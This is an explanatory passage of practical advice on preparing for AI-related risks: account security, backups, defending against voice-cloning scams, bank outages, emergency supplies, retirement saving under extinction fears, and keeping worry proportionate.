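Good evidence supports the second step. In 2019 Google reported that even a code sent by text message blocked all automated attacks in its study, 96 per cent of mass phishing and 76 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person. Physical keys stopped every attack. AI has since made convincing phishing cheaper, so text-message codes may now block a smaller share of mass phishing and targeted attacks.

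Backups let a person recover files that passwords failed to protect. A common rule is to keep three copies of anything important, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place. One copy should be on a drive that is normally unplugged, since ransomware can encrypt every drive it can reach. Restoring a few files once a year is a useful test, because people often discover that a backup failed only when they need it.

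### Checking who is calling

AI can imitate a voice from a short recording, and video no longer proves who is calling either. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fakes of senior colleagues. Criminals also use AI to impersonate relatives, typically a grandchild who calls to say they have had an accident and need money immediately.

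Listening for a robotic tone is an unreliable way to detect a cloned voice, and it gets less useful each year. Since 2024, the FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word, and to hang up and call back on a number they already know. Calling back works even if the fake is perfect, because it reaches the real person, unless a thief has taken over their phone. For large sums, it therefore helps to ask a second relative too. At work, requiring a call to a known number before anyone changes payment details would defeat most of these frauds and spare junior staff from having to challenge the boss.

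### Getting through an outage

On 2 December 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said people might consider a second bank account in case a cyberattack or technical failure cut off the first. The prime minister's office called this his personal view, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026). The head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, had raised a similar concern in October. According to Global News' *Open 2 bank accounts in case of cyberattack and AI disruptions*, Narayan also recommended software updates and two-factor authentication, and said British banks were among the best protected in the world.

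The second bank has to be separate from the first. Lloyds and Halifax, for example, belong to the same group. Eastern Eye's *Britons warned not to rely on one bank* passes on advice to check whether the banks share a licence, choose a different card network and keep some money in the second account. Even these precautions may not be enough. In October a failure in Google's cloud services disrupted Lloyds, HSBC and Revolut at the same time.

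If two banks are each out of action on 1 per cent of days and their failures are unrelated, both are down on 0.01 per cent of days, or about once in 27 years. If half of each bank's failures come from a shared cloud supplier, both are down on about 0.5 per cent of days, or nearly twice a year. A second account still helps when only one bank fails, but a little cash helps in either case. The consumer group Which? suggests cash and an emergency credit card. For someone who often runs short, these may be better than a second account, because a second overdraft is itself a risk, as critics quoted in LBC's *Minister urges Brits to open second bank account* point out.

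In a long outage, power and water matter more than payment cards. American emergency guidance recommends about a gallon of water per person per day and food for several days. A family of four would need 12 gallons of water, or about 45 litres, for three days. The British government also advises households to keep a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a charged power bank and food that needs no cooking. People who depend on medicines or electrical medical equipment should ask their doctor or supplier what to do in a power cut. For them, this is more urgent than any of the other preparations.

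Ron Lieber, who writes about personal finance for the New York Times, took the idea further on 21 November in an article about how his family would get through a week in Brooklyn if American infrastructure went offline. Palfrey (2026) reports in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* that many friends and relatives forwarded him the article and that he soon had a large battery charging in the dining room. A week is a reasonable upper limit for most city households to prepare for, and much of what they would need would also be useful in a storm.

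Some people go much further. *Tehnologia a devenit malefică*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's retelling of another New York Times article, describes online teachers who show large audiences how to use two-way radios, download the whole of Wikipedia and block signals with special pouches. Downloading a map and a first-aid guide is cheap and could help. The pouches protect against very little that is likely to happen to an ordinary household. A private stockpile would not save a family from an AI that had taken control of the world.

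### Savings and skills

Some people who expect a catastrophe have stopped saving for old age. *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026) reports that Nate Soares, who puts the chance of AI ending humanity at over 50 per cent, no longer pays into his retirement account. A simple model shows how strongly a person must expect a catastrophe to justify not saving.

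Imagine a person who divides money between now and later, cares equally about both, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of spending in either period. With no risk of catastrophe, the best choice is to save half. If there is a chance p that the saved money will never be of use, the best share to save is

(1 − p) / (2 − p)

If the chance of disaster is 25 per cent, this person should save 43 per cent of the money instead of half. If it is 50 per cent, they should save a third. Saving nothing makes sense only if disaster is certain. Real retirement decisions are more complicated, and AI could also make everyone richer, which would reduce the need to save. But someone could also lose their job to AI next year, and an emergency fund of a few months' spending would then be more useful than almost any investment. The same uncertainty is a reason not to put everything into AI companies'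 shares, especially for people who work in the industry and could lose their job and savings together.

Advice about skills is less certain, because nobody knows which jobs will change most. Kiplinger's *Forget the Fear of AI Replacing Workers* argues that the number of jobs and businesses AI creates may matter more than the number it replaces. Even if that is true of the whole economy, it may not help a translator in her fifties. Learning to use AI well in one's present job, and to notice when it is wrong, costs little and is useful soon. An expensive degree chosen only because it looks safe from AI is much riskier.

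### How much worry and effort is reasonable

Many informed people think the alarm is excessive. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, also based on the New York Times, reports that professional forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent, and that some experts expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. Others see the researchers around Berkeley as an echo chamber, since many of them share houses and offices and make similar predictions. Palfrey, who takes the harms seriously, suspects that some executives issue warnings partly to advertise how advanced their products are.

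These are good reasons to doubt the highest estimates, but the low ones have problems too. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a median of about 0.4 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. They also gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved. Underestimating progress does not make them wrong about extinction, but it is a reason to trust their estimate less. A reader can decide what to do without settling the dispute. The danger would justify writing a letter even if the risk were well under 1 per cent, and looking after one's long-term health would still be wise if it were 25 per cent.

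Antena 3 reports that some people in the AI safety movement are postponing children or neglecting health problems that they expect AI to solve soon. If they are wrong, they will live with the consequences for decades. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who read predictions of human extinction on her phone after taking her children to school and suddenly stopped in the street. Her reaction is understandable, but reading more such posts would not have made her children safer.

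Someone with a job and a family might reasonably spend one weekend securing accounts, making backups and buying supplies, then an afternoon every six months contacting representatives and checking that the backups still work. People with more time, money or conviction can join a group. Madhavapeddy reads news through feeds he chose himself instead of those selected by a social network, a practical way to stay informed without constant alarm. Anyone whose worry keeps them from sleeping or working should talk to a doctor, whether or not the worry is justified.
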